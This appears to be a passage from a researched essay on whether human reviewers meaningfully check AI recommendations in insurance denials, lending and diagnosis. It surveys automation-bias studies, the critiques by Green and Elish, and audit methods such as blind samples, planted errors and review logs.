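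*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) analysed 11,802 referrals from before and after the tool was introduced. Staff investigated 66% of the cases that the tool labelled mandatory, and 57% of those it labelled by mistake. They were better at catching the tool's errors when it underestimated the risk. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and around 30% of the rest.

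Staff still followed the mistaken label more often than not, although some of those calls may have justified an investigation for other reasons. They had advantages that many reviewers lack. They knew what the caller had said, had learned the job before the tool existed, and could still find the correct information in the original records.

Experiments on doctors have been less encouraging. In a 2023 study in JAMA, Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians written cases with advice from systematically biased diagnostic models. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), the advice made the clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of the model's output didn't eliminate the effect.

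Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by a model's wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

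Training in AI's weaknesses doesn't solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the suggestions for three cases. That group averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the doctors with error-free suggestions. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the suggestions, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so some doctors in the first group probably avoided the errors because they didn't read the suggestions.

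The harm from incorrect AI feedback can be much smaller. In a radiography study, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, diagnostic accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. Among students, the drop was 9.6 points.

None of these experiments tested insurers' medical directors. A doctor making a diagnosis wants to find out what is wrong with the patient, whereas a medical director works for a company that saves money if she agrees with a denial. Real errors may also be rarer than those planted in the experiments, which would give reviewers less reason to look for them.

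Human reviewers can also introduce mistakes. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) considers a lender who overrides a model's favourable but uncertain prediction and refuses the loan. If lenders do this more often to members of a protected group, human review makes discrimination worse. An override rate that counts only the adverse recommendations that reviewers reject would miss these refusals.

### Whether explanations help reviewers

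An explanation could help a reviewer spot a bad recommendation, or it could make that recommendation more persuasive. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups. One group worked without AI. The other three each saw one form of GPT-4 output, which was a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases.

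Those who saw the step-by-step reasoning did best. Their accuracy was 12.2 percentage points higher than without AI and 7.2 points higher than with the bare diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify errors, but their figures support this only in comparison with the ranked list:

| What the radiologist saw | How often they gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it was wrong |
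| --- | --- |
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 25.0–30.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 30.4% |
| Ranked list of five | 63.3–80.0% (first diagnosis on the list) |

Reasoning was therefore no better than a bare diagnosis at stopping radiologists from repeating GPT-4's mistakes. It probably helped because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it didn't, and because radiologists were somewhat more likely to accept correct diagnoses that came with reasoning.

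Pictures of what influenced a model's prediction may help reviewers little beyond the prediction itself. In one study covered by the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding visual explanations raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not statistically significant.

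Citations are closer to what a medical director sees in a drafted denial, which typically refers to a policy and to facts in the record. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested citations with 46 physicians working in dermatology. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw a language model's answer with the passages it cited, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and could revise their own answer. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

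In 48 cases the physician was right at first and the model was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the citations supported the model, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign the apparent support at random, so physicians who already doubted their answers may have been more inclined to see it. The result is still worrying for coverage reviews, because the physicians had committed to an answer before seeing the model's and had read the cited passages, yet they often changed to the wrong answer when a passage seemed to support it.

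*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports more hopeful results from a field experiment in which loan officers evaluated applications with an algorithm. The officers had either limited or rich information about the applicant, and only some saw the algorithm's rationale. The officers and the algorithm together made better decisions than either did alone.

In Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Lu explains that showing evaluators the algorithm's rationale hardly changed how often they disagreed with it, but made their overrides more accurate. Evaluators could see when the factors the algorithm highlighted were inconsistent with each other. The collaboration reduced wrongful rejections without significantly increasing risky approvals. An insurer or bank that tracked only its override rate would have missed most of this improvement. In *1 + 1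 > 2?*, which describes another microloan experiment, Lu and Zhang found that evaluators did best when they had both plenty of information and the machine's explanations.

One possible reason for the difference is that a list of factors can expose a model's mistake because nobody chose the factors to be convincing, whereas a language model writes its rationale to fit its answer. The loan evaluators also had their own information to compare with the algorithm's.

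Less information from an AI can sometimes lead to better decisions. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, asked 150 loan specialists to approve or deny simplified versions of real applications. Specialists who learned only whether the AI's score was above 50% were 4 percentage points more accurate than those who saw the exact score, and 6 points more accurate than those without AI. But the specialists here knew nothing useful that the AI didn't, so deferring to it was a good strategy. An underwriter looking at an unexplained payslip may have useful information that the AI lacks. An insurer also can't prove that its reviewers are independent by showing that they are accurate, since deferring to the AI may have made them accurate.

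Reviewers may also choose not to read an explanation. In an experiment reported in *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as loan officers and allocated real $10,000 loans using an AI's predictions. Recruiting News Network's *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* reports that there were 2,512 participants, all recruited online. Participants overrode the AI more often when an explanation showed that it had penalised borrowers for being female or non-White. But given the choice, about 80% looked at the risk scores and only about 45% at the explanations, according to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*. In one condition that drew attention to fairness, participants who earned more if the loan was repaid were about 10 percentage points more likely to skip the explanation than those with neutral pay.

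Chan also found that people undervalue explanations when they have relevant knowledge of their own. Participants considered a borrower whom the AI had labelled high risk, possibly because of a gap in employment. They then learned that the borrower had spent the gap earning a professional certificate. This made an explanation more useful, because it could show whether the AI had misjudged the gap, but the amount participants would pay for one fell by 25.6%.

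Information that loan officers have and the model lacks seems to matter outside experiments too. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a small-business lender and found that officers added more to profits when decisions used more "soft" information, which is hard to put into a model.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

The technology-policy scholar Ben Green doubts that human review is much of a safeguard. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 40 policies that require people to oversee algorithms and argued that people can't do the oversight these policies require. Because the policies assume otherwise, he argued, they make faulty algorithms look acceptable and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility. Green therefore wants agencies, before adopting an algorithm, to justify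 using one at all and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works.

Green also notes, in the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), that overseers are on tight schedules with many cases to review. A medical director with 121,000 denials in two months would be an extreme example.

The Allegheny staff and the loan evaluators who corrected their algorithm caught real errors, which suggests that oversight can work when people have independent information and time to use it. Green's conclusion that people are unable to oversee algorithms is therefore too general. Removing the reviewer would also remove the only person who could notice that a scanned letter documents a patient's physiotherapy.

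But he is still right to demand evidence, since the results vary so much with the task and the design. That demand counts most against rules such as Nebraska's, which an insurer can arguably satisfy by adding a signature, but it also applies to WISeR, which relies on clinicians to confirm refusals. Spatola (2026) points out in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that human review is nonetheless becoming the default safeguard in US rules on government AI.

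### Elish's moral crumple zone

Requiring a human signature can also be unfair to the person who signs. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares such people to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A *moral crumple zone* instead protects the technological system, by putting the blame on the nearest human operator. Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) gives the example of airline pilots, who are legally responsible for the plane even while software flies it.

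Earnest employees were in a similar position when they had to give reasons for a model's refusals without knowing why it had refused. If an applicant had complained about a false reason, the company could have blamed the employee who chose it.

The comparison with pilots is weaker for medical directors, because a pilot may have only seconds to take over from a failing autopilot, whereas a doctor can decline to sign a denial until she has read the record. A doctor who signs fifty denials in ten seconds can't plausibly claim she had no choice. Still, her employer chose the software, what appears on her screen and how many cases she must finish. Unlike Shapley values, shares of responsibility don't have to add up to a fixed total, so the doctor can be fully responsible for signing without reading while the company is also fully responsible for a system that depends on her doing so.

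The patients in the lawsuits over PxDx and nH Predict are also suing the companies, not individual doctors. The doctors' signatures still protect the companies by supporting the claim that a human made the decision.

### Tests for rubber-stamp review

An insurer could estimate the flag's influence on reviewers by hiding it in a random half of the flagged cases. In the 1,000-request example, reviewers would deny about 90 of the 100 cases where they see the flag and 55 of the 100 where it is hidden. The difference is 35 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 11.

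Hiding the flag isn't enough if reviewers see only flagged cases, because they will know that the model flagged every request. The insurer would have to mix in some of the 800 requests that the model approved. This would also show how many of those requests reviewers would have denied, and the insurer could honour the automatic approvals whatever the reviewers concluded. A blind sample still wouldn't detect a reviewer who is equally careless with and without the flag, and it can't identify which patients the flag affected.

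The insurer could test reviewers by adding cases with recommendations it knows are wrong, such as a denial for missing physiotherapy when page nine of the file documents it. If a reviewer accepts all 20 wrong recommendations in a test, her true rate of catching them is very probably below 14%. The test also needs correct recommendations, since someone who rejects everything would otherwise get a perfect score. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends using known-wrong cases in training as well.

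Testing reviewers with planted errors shows only whether they catch the kinds of mistakes that someone thought to plant. A reviewer might reliably find missing documents but never question a bad coverage policy. She might also learn to recognise the test cases, or be more careful while a test is under way.

Software can easily log how long a reviewer spends on each case and which records she opens. If a doctor spends ten seconds on a 200-page record, or never opens it, she can't have read it. A long time is much weaker evidence that she did read it, because she may leave a file open while doing something else, and requiring a minimum time would encourage that. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians read the cited passages and still often gave up correct answers. A short review can also be adequate if the plan plainly excludes the treatment.

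A good log of a decision would record what the model produced, who saw it and when, what the reviewer concluded before and after seeing it, and what she changed in a drafted letter. It could show whether UnitedHealth's medical directors saw the forecast, or whether a coordinator moved a review date. But it wouldn't record what the reviewer was thinking, or pressure that managers applied outside the system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests requiring reviewers to give a reason when they agree with the model as well as when they disagree. That would help only if reviewers wrote the reasons themselves, since a language model could supply a plausible one for every case.

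*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also recommends that reviewers with throughput targets be able to override the model without harming their careers. An investigator can't tell from a log whether they can, and would need the kind of pay and disciplinary records that the judge in *Lokken* ordered UnitedHealth to produce.

Blind samples and planted errors measure how a group of reviewers behaves, so they are more useful to a regulator than to a patient. A patient who wants to know about her own denial needs the log. If it shows that nobody opened her record, she can argue that she never got the clinician's decision her plan promised, without proving that she was one of the 70.
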